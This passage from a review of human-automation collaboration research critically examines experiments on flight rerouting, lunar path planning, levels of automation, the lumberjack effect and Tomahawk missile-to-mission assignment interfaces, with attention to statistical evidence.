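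Case 2 favoured the computer. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the pilot could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The two detours were about the same length, but the southern one looked shorter because the storm there looked smaller. The northern detour had tailwinds, while the southern one had headwinds. Four sketchers chose the southern route, compared with one pilot in the on-request group and none in the automatic group. A difference that large would arise by chance slightly less than 5% of the time. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

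Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map. The pilots who had the computer's help chose better, but not all of them did so by studying the winds. Only three of the ten in the on-request group looked at the winds, fewer than among the sketchers. The search tool had given these pilots a northern route. Because it looked for the shortest route within the pilot's limits, the tailwind may have been partly luck.

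For Case 3, the group deliberately picked a situation in which the computer's first suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms covered a wide area between Cheyenne and San Antonio. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. When the computer searched for a route with no turbulence or precipitation, it returned one to the east that passed between two large, severe storms. It found a much better route to the west when the search allowed light turbulence and light precipitation.

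The eastern route met the stricter limits only because the computer treated the forecast as certain. It counted a narrow gap between two severe storms as clear air because the gap would stay open if both storms moved exactly as forecast. But summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could well have grown together. Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, as did three in the on-request group and one sketcher.

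Case 4 had no clear right answer. A single storm stood near Dallas on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Passing north of it saved about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was drifting slowly north-east, and pilots' rule of thumb is to pass a thunderstorm on the upwind side. Some pilots in every group went north, some went south, and one in each group kept to the original route. Seven pilots in the automatic group took the computer's northern route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference too small to mean much. Experienced pilots weigh fuel against risk differently, so a planner with one fixed objective function will disagree with some of them even when it works perfectly.

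### How careful pilots accepted a bad route

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored routes in both directions rather than just glancing at the eastern route and accepting it. This group explored more than either of the others, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.022).

The think-aloud records suggest instead that several pilots went wrong by choosing a route through elimination. They noted the computer's eastern route, then produced a western one by drawing it or relaxing the limits. They rejected the western route only because it met moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. That left the eastern route, which they took without asking how the storms beside it might develop. One of these pilots said in the interview afterwards that the western route was preferable.

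Marquez and Cummings suggest that pilots may have chosen badly because they explored less once they had a solution in front of them. That fits Case 1 but not Case 3, where the group that explored most also made the poor choice most often. The problem in Case 3 was that the pilots looked for faults in their own alternative more carefully than in the route they already had.

Drawing a route by hand gave only partial protection. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route found it without any suggestion, picking the safest-looking leg at each waypoint. From Pueblo, Colorado, this pilot chose Amarillo over Tucumcari, New Mexico, because Amarillo was farther from a storm. The next leg, to Wichita Falls, took the route between the two severe storms. Each step was sensible on its own, but the pilot never compared the whole eastern route with a western one. This pilot, too, preferred the western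 route when interviewed.

The pilot also made the simpler mistake of planning the start of the flight from the forecast map, when the current map was the relevant one. The forecast showed storms just south of Pueblo that were not on the current map. Other pilots made the same error, and seem not to have realised which map was on the screen.

Working leg by leg drew the sketchers' attention to a risky leg in Case 1, but made them miss a better route in Case 3. They also struggled with the number of possible routes. In Case 3, two of them made six attempts each before settling on a route, and another routed the plane all the way round the eastern side of the weather, using 24% more fuel than the western route.

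### How much the experiment can support

Smith and colleagues write that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". This compares four pilots with one, and they report no significance test. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.30, meaning that a gap at least this wide would appear in roughly three out of ten experiments even if the design made no difference. The researchers chose this case because the tool's suggestion was bad, so the 40% figure doesn't estimate how often such a tool would mislead pilots in service.

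The comparison between the automatic and on-request groups is weaker still. It rests on a single pilot, so it cannot show that an unrequested suggestion does more harm than a requested one. The default limits may also have contributed to the difference. The automatic version always began with limits that allowed only perfectly smooth, dry air, whereas pilots using the on-request version had to choose the limits themselves. At least one pilot in that group allowed light turbulence and light precipitation from the start, got the western route on the first search and took it.

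The pilots' spoken reasoning is probably better evidence than the counts. It led Smith and colleagues to reject "overreliance" as an explanation, since the word describes the result but not how it came about. They also rejected the simple remedy of automating less to keep people involved. Even a pilot who draws every leg may miss the winds or the best side of the storm.

They proposed instead that the computer produce the best route in each general direction, for example one north of a storm and one south, and leave the comparison to the pilot. The pilot would then have a reason to look at the weather on both sides. They also suggested that the software could warn the pilot when a route ran too close to a developing storm, or withhold such routes. They were cautious about these ideas because pilots might focus on the computer's two or three options and overlook a better route that it had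 not produced.

In *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) repeated the Testbed experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights for a living. In *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) concluded from the results for both pilots and dispatchers that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect how a person assesses the situation and weighs the alternatives if it comes early in their evaluation of a problem.

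A pilot with sole authority over the route scores 2 as decider, whichever version is on the screen. But by the time the pilot chooses, a first route drawn by the computer may already have influenced which maps the pilot opened and which risks came to mind.

None of the three versions held back the computer's route until the pilot had drawn one, so the comparison leaves open how a later suggestion would affect planning. Pilots might attend to the forecast as the sketchers did and then benefit from the computer's ability to find an efficient route, or they might defend their own route and ignore the computer's.

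In their daily work, dispatchers now receive suggestions they did not ask for. The magazine *Aerospace America* describes Flyways, a program that alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are still planning a route. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions. That rate does not show whether they accepted the right ones.

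The time available probably matters too. Marquez and Cummings summarise a 2002 experiment by Johnson, Ren and colleagues in which people had between 20 and 125 seconds to replan a route. A complete route from the computer helped most when they had less than 30 seconds, even though it was only an acceptable route, not the best available. The advantage shrank with longer deadlines, and at around one minute people did worse with more automation. Chen and Pritchett (2001) studied emergency landings and found that pilots who had a computer aid but no ready-made plan performed worst, even compared with pilots who had only paper charts. Apparently, a tool that leaves the person to draw the whole route can take up time without helping enough to make up for it.

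### Planning a walk on the Moon

In 1971 the Apollo 14 astronauts set out on foot for the rim of Cone Crater with a paper map. The light gave little contrast on the grey surface, and they had trouble telling where they were. The climb raised their heart rates and forced extra rests, and they turned back to finish other work without reaching the rim. Marquez and Cummings built a planner for the same terrain, called PATH (Planetary Aid for Traversing Humans), and used it to compare paths people drew with paths the computer drew.

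They scored paths by the quality of the light. They reasoned that anyone can look for a short path, but hardly anyone plans a walk by the angle of the sun, so the participants would have no ready instinct to fall back on. The harder of their two objective functions was the Sun Score:

SS = (cos 2θ + 2) × (cos 2φ + 2)

Here θ is the horizontal angle between the sun and the direction of travel, and φ is the sun's elevation minus the slope of the ground. A lower score is better. If φ is 30°, the second bracket equals 2.5, so walking straight towards the sun scores 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 and walking at right angles to it scores 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. The easier function, the Elevation Score, used only the second bracket.

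Twenty-seven people, mostly graduate students, had up to five minutes to plan each path. In one mode, the participant clicked on every waypoint and the computer calculated the cost. In the other, the participant picked a single waypoint inside an area marked for exploration, and the computer drew the lowest-cost path from the start through that point to the goal. In both modes, participants could edit the path and decided when to submit it. Under the same interpretation as before, the modes score (2, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 2), so they differ only in the generator role.

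| Average result | Person draws | Computer draws |
|---|---|---|
| Cost above the minimum, Elevation Score | 4.88% | 0.24% |
| Cost above the minimum, Sun Score | 15.53% | 0.25% |
| Time per path | 242 seconds | 162 seconds |
| Situation-awareness questions correct, out of 4 | 3.19 | 2.33 |

Having the computer draw the path almost eliminated the difference between the easy and hard objective functions and saved well over a minute per path, but participants knew less afterwards. After each path, they answered one question about what had been on the display, such as the position of the sun, and one about the objective function, such as how its value would change if the sun moved. Twenty-two of the 27 participants got at least three of their four answers right after drawing the paths themselves, but only 11 did after the computer had drawn them.

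Some of the gain in accuracy was built into the comparison. The researchers measured each path against the computer's minimum, using the function it had minimised, so participants in the computer-drawn mode could add error only by choosing a poor waypoint or making the path worse afterwards. The result shows that the optimiser worked and that people could guide it well enough, but not how good the paths would be if the function left out something important.

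The order of the trials is a bigger problem, because every participant drew paths by hand first and used the computer's paths second. A pilot study had suggested that the reverse order would influence how people drew. Practice could therefore explain some of the saved time, and fatigue or differences in the difficulty of the questions could explain some of the drop in correct answers. Using the computer's paths could still plausibly have contributed to the drop, since people spent less time with each problem and had less reason to study the display.

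Marquez and Cummings also conclude that the computer-drawn paths produced automation bias. The experiment supports this less well, because the computer's path costs were accurate throughout and accepting a path within 1% of the lowest-cost one is not a mistake. The lower scores on the questions are a reason to worry about what might happen when the computer is wrong, but no participant faced that situation.

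### Adjusting a path or starting again

The participants' editing may help explain why they learned more when they drew the paths. Sensitivity analysis means changing part of a plan, or one of its assumptions, to see how much the result changes. A person who moves a waypoint off a ridge and sees the cost fall sharply learns that the slope there matters. If the cost hardly changes, the waypoint's exact position is unimportant.

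When people drew their own paths, they spent about 42% of their time on such changes for the Elevation Score and 50% for the Sun Score. When the computer drew the paths, most people instead requested a complete new path with a different waypoint. This was quick, and they may reasonably have thought that editing an optimised path could only make it worse. But a new path differs from the old one in many places, so the person learns which total is lower but little about why. *Human-Automation Collaboration* (Márquez, 2007), the doctoral thesis that reports these experiments, describes manual sensitivity analysis as absent when the computer generated the path.

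Cummings, Marquez and Roy (2012), in *Human-Automated Path Planning Optimization and Decision Support*, looked more closely at how people improve a path. Their 34 participants drew every path themselves while PATH calculated the cost, so the three-tuple was (2, 1, 2) throughout. What varied was the objective function and, later, whether the calculation was accurate. There were four functions, each building on the one before:

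- Distance was the length of the path.
- Time was distance divided by walking speed, which depended on the slope.
- Metabolic cost multiplied time by the rate at which an astronaut would use energy.
- Exploration cost multiplied metabolic cost by a version of the Sun Score.

About three-quarters of the participants adjusted their original path by adding, deleting or moving waypoints, a strategy Cummings and colleagues call local sensitivity analysis. The remaining quarter preferred to draw new paths and compare them with the first, or global path regeneration. Neither strategy gave significantly lower costs.

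Local changes are unlikely to turn a path that goes east of a crater into one that goes west of it, so a planner may end up refining a path on the wrong side. Regeneration can find the other side, but it gives less information about each part of the path. The sketcher who went from Pueblo to Amarillo to Wichita Falls needed to regenerate. The pilots who rejected the western route because of some turbulence might have done better to adjust it, as one sketcher did in Case 3 by raising part of a western route to look for smoother air. In Márquez's thesis, people who made more local changes tended to have lower cost errors, although this correlation cannot show that the changes reduced the errors.

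The participants' errors did not rise steadily with the complexity of the function. As expected, they were smallest for distance, at 3% above the minimum. But the error was 26% for time, which the researchers had thought fairly simple, and 6.5% for exploration cost, which was much more complex. Cummings and colleagues think time was harder to optimise because small changes to a path caused large swings on the cost graph. In one example, a slight adjustment to a path changed its time cost by 26%, while a larger adjustment to the same path changed its exploration cost by only 2.6%.

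Much of the difference may simply come from the functions, rather than from participants being worse at planning for time. If a small detour from the best path adds 26% under one function and 2.6% under another, a person who draws equally good paths for both will have a far larger percentage error on the first.

### When the computer's costs are wrong

In the last two trials, Cummings and colleagues made PATH's cost model inaccurate for the time and exploration functions. They told the participants about the fault beforehand and showed them examples of how far the expected and actual costs could differ. The participants then had to decide how far to trust the figures while they planned.

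With the inaccurate model, the average error for exploration cost rose from 6.5% to 10.5%. The average error for time fell from 26% to 22%, but this difference was not significant. The trials with the inaccurate model reused the earlier start and goal points on a rotated map, so practice may have hidden some of the model's effect on error.

With the accurate model, only 2% of the submitted paths were worse than the person's first attempt. With the inaccurate one, six of the 34 participants submitted a time path that was worse than their first, by 17% on average. Twelve did so for exploration cost, though by only 3% on average. Revising a path is supposed to protect against a computer's mistakes, but these participants would have had better plans if they had stopped sooner.

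Participants edited the path by testing it against the computer's model, which was faulty, so moving a waypoint to lower the displayed cost did not necessarily lower the real cost. Several participants seem to have understood this. They said that once they knew about the fault, they paid more attention to the elevation profile, which showed the climbs along the path separately from the calculated cost. Some participants also had a map coloured by the lowest cost from each point to the goal. The colours made no overall difference to performance, but participants who had them improved on the time function between the accurate and inaccurate trials, while those with only contour lines did not improve significantly.

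The airline pilots in Case 3 had a similar difficulty without the warning. The experimenters told the automatic group that the suggested route assumed no turbulence and no precipitation, but not that the computer treated the forecast as certain. The pilots could change a route and see the effect on fuel, arrival time and predicted turbulence, and by those measures the eastern route could look acceptable. To find its weakness, they needed to keep the route fixed and move the storms, for example by shifting each one 30 miles and checking whether the gap was still open.

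## A simulated control task with ten divisions of labour

The pilots and the moonwalk planners always made the final choice themselves. Mica Endsley and David Kaber ran an experiment in which the computer sometimes made that choice, and often carried out the plan as well. They described the results first in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) and then in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999).

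Endsley and Kaber divided the control of a process into four functions. Monitoring means scanning displays to see what state the system is in. Generating means working out options or strategies for reaching the goals, selecting means deciding on one of them, and implementing means carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation by whether a person, a computer or both together perform each function. They intended the levels for work such as air traffic control and advanced manufacturing, where several tasks compete for one person's attention.

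| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action Support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
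| 7. Rigid System | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

"Supervisory Control" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, since most of the ten levels would count as supervisory control in Sheridan's sense.

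Four functions with three possible settings each allow 81 combinations, so the ten levels are only a sample. Some of these levels differ in just one function, which makes it possible to isolate that function's effect. Levels 3, 5 and 7 differ only in who generates the options, and levels 5, 6 and 8 differ only in who selects one. Manual Control and Action Support differ in both monitoring and implementing, so comparing them cannot show which kind of help caused any difference in results.

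Generating closely matches HACT's generator role, although "both" could mean any generator score from 1 to −1. Selecting is close to the decider's role, but the table does not show who holds a veto. HACT has no role for implementing, because it comes after the decision.

### Boxes moving towards a deadline

Participants watched boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached the deadline. An unfinished elimination earned nothing, and nobody could clear every box on the screen, so participants needed a strategy. For example, starting on a box that needs five seconds of work would be pointless if it will reach the deadline in four.

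Thirty university students performed the task in four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. The experimenters could check the answers against the true state of the simulation. The students also rated their workload.

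Thirty students did four trials each, for a total of 120. If the experimenters spread these evenly over the ten levels, each level had only twelve trials, six of which included failures. A difference between two levels could therefore depend on a few people, and finding no significant difference is weak evidence that two levels work equally well.

### Handing over the implementation

During normal operation, the students benefited most from help with implementation. They addressed the most tasks under Action Support and Batch Processing, where they made all the plans and the computer either helped carry them out or carried them out alone. They did considerably better at these two levels than under Manual Control, and better than at levels where the computer also helped generate or select options.

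After a failure, however, students who had been using Batch Processing or Automated Decision Making took longer to regain control and then addressed fewer tasks by hand. At both levels, they had been queuing boxes in advance for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think planning ahead drew the students' attention away from what was happening at that moment, including the failure.

Batch Processing was therefore among the best levels in normal running and among the worst for recovery. Whether it is worth using depends partly on how often the automation fails. Suppose an operator using it gains two boxes a minute over another level but loses ten more boxes at each failure. Batch Processing is then better overall as long as failures are more than five minutes apart. In a control room, though, one failure may do harm that no gain in routine efficiency can offset.

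The staged failures differed from most real ones in two ways. They took up three minutes in every ten, so the students probably came to expect them, and someone who has gone a year without a failure might recover more slowly. The automation also stopped completely, which is easier to notice than a bad route suggested by software that is still working, as in Case 3. The experiment tested how well people take over, but it provides little evidence of how well they spot a bad plan.

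The abstract of the 1999 paper concludes in general terms that removing people from implementation harms recovery. But the computer also did all the implementing at levels 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the 1997 account singles out only levels 3 and 8. The feature those two levels have in common is the queue, which the table does not show. A queue affects the point at which people commit to a plan, and that has more to do with HACT's moderator than with any of the four functions.

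The experiment had no separate moderator. The moving boxes set the pace at every level, and neither the student nor the computer had the job of starting or ending a round of planning. The results therefore cannot show whether a division of labour that failed at this pace would have succeeded if the student had controlled the pace.

### Generating options together

The 1999 paper reports that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. In the earlier account, students addressed fewer tasks at levels 4, 5, 6 and 8, where they and the computer both generated options, than at levels 2 and 3, where they generated every option themselves.

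This matters for HACT because a designer could easily aim for the balanced score of 0, at the centre of the scale, even though HACT's creators do not claim that this score gives the best results.

Kaber and Endsley suggest that generating options may have overloaded the students. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the students generated all the options themselves under Action Support and Batch Processing and did better. The extra load more likely came from sharing the job with the computer. A student who receives the computer's options while forming a strategy has to read them, judge them and compare them with the strategy.

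In a fast task, even a little extra reading slows the operator considerably. Suppose an operator working alone clears a box every three seconds, or 20 a minute. If looking at the computer's options adds one second per box, the operator clears only 15. The shared strategy would then match working alone only if each box were worth a third more on average. A dispatcher planning a twelve-minute ambulance trip would hardly notice the extra second.

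A defender of shared generation could therefore reply, with good reason, that the experiment tested particular interfaces in an unusually hurried task. In the flight-planning experiment, pilots shared generation by setting limits for the computer's search, rather than by working through a second set of options every few seconds. People can also share work at a slower pace, for example by agreeing the priorities once and letting the computer apply them to many boxes.

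The number of boxes that reached the deadline also complicates the result, because one of the joint levels was among the best on this measure. The fewest boxes expired under Rigid System, where the computer generated the options, and Automated Decision Making, where the student and the computer generated them together. The most expired under Manual Control. An operator can clear many easy boxes while urgent ones expire, or clear fewer boxes but choose them better. In an ambulance service, the number of boxes cleared would resemble the number of trips completed, and the number expired would resemble the number of patients nobody reached in time. Most dispatchers would care more about the number of patients not reached.

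The experiment refutes the idea that a balanced role always performs best, but it does not show that people and computers should avoid generating options together.

### Letting the computer select

Who selected the option made little difference to performance. When the student and computer generated options together, performance did not differ significantly between sharing the selection, as in Blended Decision Making, and leaving it to either one alone. When the computer generated the options, performance also did not differ significantly between selection by the student and selection by the computer.

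Automated selection reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but the improvement appeared only in questions about what the situation meant, such as which tasks had priority and which were complete. Students answered these questions better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where they did not have to select options alone, than at any other level, including Manual Control.

Perhaps surprisingly, students who had handed over the whole task understood it better than students who were doing it by hand. Kaber and Endsley's explanation is that the students who had to monitor, generate and select had too little time left to look at the boxes. In the less hurried PATH experiment, by contrast, awareness was lower when the computer drew the path. It seems plausible that automation improves awareness when it relieves someone who is overloaded, and reduces it when the person would have had time to look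 anyway.

Students using Automated Decision Making were among those who understood the situation best, but they were also among the slowest to regain control.

Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, tested five of the levels with 30 people who also had to watch a gauge. It varied the share of time the automation was on, from none to all. Batch Processing again gave the best performance overall, though not when the automation ran continuously. The closest of the other four levels differed from it in at least two functions, so this result cannot isolate the effect of joint generation. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, again found better situation awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or implementing. This work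 came from the same researchers and used the same kind of task, so it is not an independent replication.

### The lumberjack effect

Other researchers have looked for a more general pattern using a combined measure, the "degree of automation", which rises when a computer does more at one stage of the work or takes on later stages as well. According to the lumberjack effect, a higher degree of automation makes routine work better and easier but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

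Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, report that their earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments supported this pattern. The rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance averaged 0.51 in routine running, but −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown. (A value of 1 would mean that performance always rose with automation, and −1 that it always fell.)

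Endsley and Kaber's experiment was one of the 18. The correlation between the total amount of automation and performance after a breakdown was only about 0.03, so the amount of automation hardly predicted how well the students recovered. This makes sense if the queue slowed them down, since one of the two queuing levels is near the bottom of the scale and the other is near the top.

The meta-analysis found the largest drawbacks where automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Among experiments with this kind of automation, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them seem to have measured it, so the figure is much less secure than it looks. The warning about automating the selection of actions is still worth taking seriously.

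Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead studied licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and performance after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

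Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The automation guided the crews through procedures, but the failure was in a valve in the plant. Automation that is still working might well help people deal with a broken valve, whatever happens when the automation itself breaks down. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and it had only eight crews in each condition. Its awareness questions were about how important various readings were, which an experienced operator may know without having looked at them. The crews' ratings of their own experience of being out of the loop did follow the predicted trend.

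The point about the valve seems decisive for recovery, but it does not show that the lumberjack effect occurs in professional settings. There was already little evidence that it does, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the effect's relevance to complex real work remains an open question.

A larger recent experiment supports part of the pattern, though again with students. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students did a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close and whether to intervene. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Both versions missed the same six of the 30 conflicts.

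Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed. In that time, an aircraft at 510 knots, a typical cruising speed for an airliner, covers about 1.7 nautical miles, and the simulation required five miles of separation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The faster students, who used the highlighting software, also raised more false alarms, so they may have been faster partly because they were more ready to intervene.

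Students were less likely to catch a missed conflict when their workload or fatigue had recently been higher than usual for them. This contrasts with the common explanation that operators recover poorly because automation leaves them with too little to do. An earlier experiment by the same group found no effect of workload, so the workload result needs repeating before anyone builds a system that changes its level of automation when an operator reports being busy.

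In Endsley and Kaber's terms, the highlighting software helped only with monitoring, while the more automated version also generated, selected and implemented a solution. The 12.1-second delay could come from any of these three added functions, or from all of them together. A third version, in which the software proposed a new altitude and waited for the student to approve it, would have helped separate their effects.

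## Assigning Tomahawk missiles to missions

HACT's designers ran an experiment in which they tried to change only the generator role. They built three interfaces for assigning Tomahawk missiles to missions. The interfaces differed in how much the computer did to produce the plan, but in all three the person controlled the pace and made the final choice.

The Tomahawk is a long-range missile that follows a planned route to a target on land. The US Navy fires it from ships and submarines, and first used it in combat in the Gulf War of 1990–1991. Planners were still assigning the missiles to missions by hand when Kuykendall (1998) warned, in *Optimizing selection of Tomahawk Cruise Missiles*, that this could lead to inefficient matches and unnecessary delay.

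The missiles differ in warhead and navigation equipment, so they are not interchangeable. Some carry a single explosive charge (a unitary warhead), some scatter many small ones (submunitions), and some have a warhead built to penetrate hard cover. For navigation, some use GPS, some use scene matching, which compares a stored image of the target area with the view from the missile, and some have both.

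Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, treat the warhead and navigation equipment as hard constraints, so a missile without the right ones cannot fly the mission. They add three soft constraints: the mission's priority, the missile's firing rate (their term for the probability that it hits the target) and the days to port (how soon the ship is due back in harbour). Normally, a planner should cover high-priority missions first, using missiles with a high firing rate from ships due back in harbour soon.

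### A small match worked by hand

Suppose a planner has three missiles for four missions, each of which needs one missile.

| Mission | Priority | Warhead needed | Navigation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command post | High | Unitary | GPS |
| Bunker | High | Penetrating | GPS |
| Radar station | Medium | Unitary | Scene matching |
| Airfield | Low | Submunition | GPS |

| Missile | Warhead | Navigation | Firing rate | Days to port |
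|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unitary | Both | 95% | 4 |
| 2 | Unitary | GPS | 85% | 20 |
| 3 | Submunition | GPS | 90% | 10 |

The hard constraints settle two missions immediately. No missile has a penetrating warhead, so the bunker gets no missile even though it is one of the most important missions. Missile 3 fits only the airfield, the least important mission, so it is assigned there.

Missiles 1 and 2 can both attack the command post, but only missile 1 can attack the radar station. Missile 1 has the higher firing rate and its ship leaves sooner, which favor using it on the command post. If the planner does so, however, missile 2 has no target and the radar station goes uncovered. If the planner uses missile 2 on the command post instead, the strike covers three missions rather than two, but the chance of hitting the command post falls from 95% to 85%.

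The better plan depends on how much each target matters. Suppose a hit is worth 60 points on a high-priority target, 30 on a medium one and 10 on a low one. The two-mission plan has an expected value of 0.95 × 60 + 0.90 × 10 = 66 points, and the three-mission plan has 0.85 × 60 + 0.95 × 30 + 0.90 × 10 = 88.5 points. The larger strike scores higher unless the command post is worth more than 9.5 times as much as the radar station, and a commander might well judge that it is on a particular night. The points also exclude the value of the missile that the smaller strike leaves in reserve, on a ship that will stay in the area for another 20 days.

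Navy planners have to think about such reserves. *Optimizing Assignment of Tomahawk Cruise Missile Missions to Firing Units* (Newman, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2009) describes several aims that can conflict. Planners prefer not to use an "overqualified" missile, one with capabilities the mission does not need. They also want to leave each ship able to strike again, and to fire first from ships that are about to leave. In the invented match, missile 1 is overqualified for the command post because it has scene matching, but it is on the ship that leaves first.

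Newman and colleagues give an example with two ships and three types of missile. A destroyer carries two T1s, one T2 and one T3, and a cruiser carries one T1, two T2s and one T3. Each ship can power up only one missile at a time. One mission needs a T1. The other can use a T1 or a T2, but a T2 is better because the mission doesn't need all of a T1's capabilities. The two missiles must launch together, so each ship has to fire one.

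Both sensible plans use one T1 and one T2, so they leave the same missiles overall. But if the cruiser fires the T1, both remaining T1s are on the destroyer and both remaining T2s are on the cruiser, so the ships can no longer launch two T1s or two T2s at once. If the destroyer fires the T1, each ship keeps one missile of each type and can take part in either kind of strike. Newman and colleagues think a planner could solve this case by inspection, but not a strike with many missions, several ships and conflicting launch times.

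### Three interfaces with different generator scores

The laboratory task left out most of these complications, but the planner still had to compare many missions and missiles on several characteristics at once. HACT's designers gave the three interfaces the following scores.

| Interface | What the planner works with | Three-tuple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tables of missions and missiles, with sorting, summaries and warnings about incompatible pairs | (2, 1, 2) |
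| 2 | The same tables, plus a computer search that the planner steers by choosing and ranking criteria | (2, 0, 2) |
| 3 | A graphical display and a similar search, with fewer criteria to choose from | (2, −1, 2) |

In Interface 2, the planner picks the criteria that matter and ranks them. The computer then runs a heuristic search called Automatch, which uses shortcuts to find a plan quickly but doesn't guarantee the best one. The planner can keep the result, edit it by hand, or change the criteria and search again. The planner can also ignore Automatch and build the whole plan from the tables, as in Interface 1.

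The invented match shows why the editing matters. Suppose a search takes the missions in order of priority and gives each one the available missile with the highest firing rate. It will assign missile 1 to the command post and have no suitable missile left for the radar station. In Interface 2, the planner can see in the tables that missile 2 is unused and also fits the command post, then assign it there and move missile 1 to the radar station. Interface 3 did not offer the raw tables, and the planner could use its sensitivity analysis tools only after the computer had produced a solution.

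Twenty US Navy personnel who would use a tool like this in service took part in the test. Their performance with Interfaces 1 and 2 did not differ significantly (p = 0.119). They did significantly worse with Interface 3 than with Interface 1 (p = 0.011) or Interface 2 (p = 0.031).

### Did the generator role cause the drop?

HACT's designers concluded that the difference in performance must have come from the generator role, because the moderator and decider scores were 2 in all three interfaces. In their view, operators managed equally well when they led the work or shared it evenly with the computer, and struggled when the computer led.

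The inference is unsound because the interfaces differed in more than the generator role. Interface 3 also replaced tables with graphics and took away the raw data. Operators may have found the graphics hard to read, or may have needed a detail that the display no longer showed. The designers mention trust and display design as factors that probably affected the results, which is difficult to reconcile with their firm conclusion about the generator.

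Two more interfaces would have helped to separate the explanations.

| Criteria for the search | Tables of raw data | Graphical display |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | Interface 2 | Missing |
| Fewer | Missing | Interface 3 |

If operators had done badly with tables and fewer criteria, the restricted search would be the likely cause. If they had done badly with graphics and the full set of criteria, the display would be the more likely cause. They might also have done badly only when graphics were combined with fewer criteria, perhaps because people can tolerate a limited search as long as they can check its output against the data.

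The statistical evidence is weakest for the most important comparison, between Interfaces 2 and 3. Both had a search, so comparing them is the closest the experiment comes to testing shared against computer-led generation. But making three pairwise comparisons increases the probability of getting a low p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for this, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by three, giving about 0.017. The difference between Interfaces 1 and 3 is significant at this stricter threshold, but the difference between Interfaces 2 and 3 is not, unless the designers had already corrected their figures.

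With only 20 people, the p-value of 0.119 is also weak evidence that Interfaces 1 and 2 were equally good.

The moonwalk experiment gives another reason to doubt that the generator score explains the result. Its two modes had the same three-tuples as Interfaces 1 and 3, yet the computer-drawn paths were far better. PATH optimised the measure of success directly, whereas Automatch was a heuristic based on a few criteria. The quality of the search and how closely its criteria match the measure of success, neither of which HACT scores, may matter more than whether the person or the computer leads the work.

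HACT's designers also used the experiment to show how the taxonomy might guide a redesign. They suggest that raising the moderator's level in Interface 3 may be better than lowering the generator's. This is impossible on their own scale, because the moderator's level was already at its maximum of 2. They may have been thinking of the older ten-level scale, on which a higher number means more automation. If so, they were proposing to give the computer some of the moderator's work, which would lower the level to 1 or 0 on their own scale. The software could, for example, prompt the planner to look again at an uncovered high-priority mission. This might help, but the experiment did not test it, because the planner controlled the pace in every interface.

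### The case for the steered search

Clare, Cummings and colleagues report in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that planners using Interface 2's customisable search did need significantly fewer steps than those working by hand with the tables, with no significant difference in performance. They conclude that the search reduced overall workload.

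That is plausible, but steps are an imperfect measure of effort, and a planner could take fewer of them and find the work just as tiring. Sorting a table takes little thought, while one call to Automatch may leave the planner puzzling over why a mission has no missile.

Endsley and Kaber's students did worse when they shared the generator role with the computer, but their task was far more hurried. Clare and colleagues note that the missile task did not require decisions within seconds, so planners had time to examine the computer's output.

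Cummings and Bruni later recommended that designers weigh workload against performance. By that standard, the steered search is a reasonable choice for a busy planner even if its plans are no better than manual ones, though a planner with plenty of time has less reason to use it.

### Ninety seconds to replan

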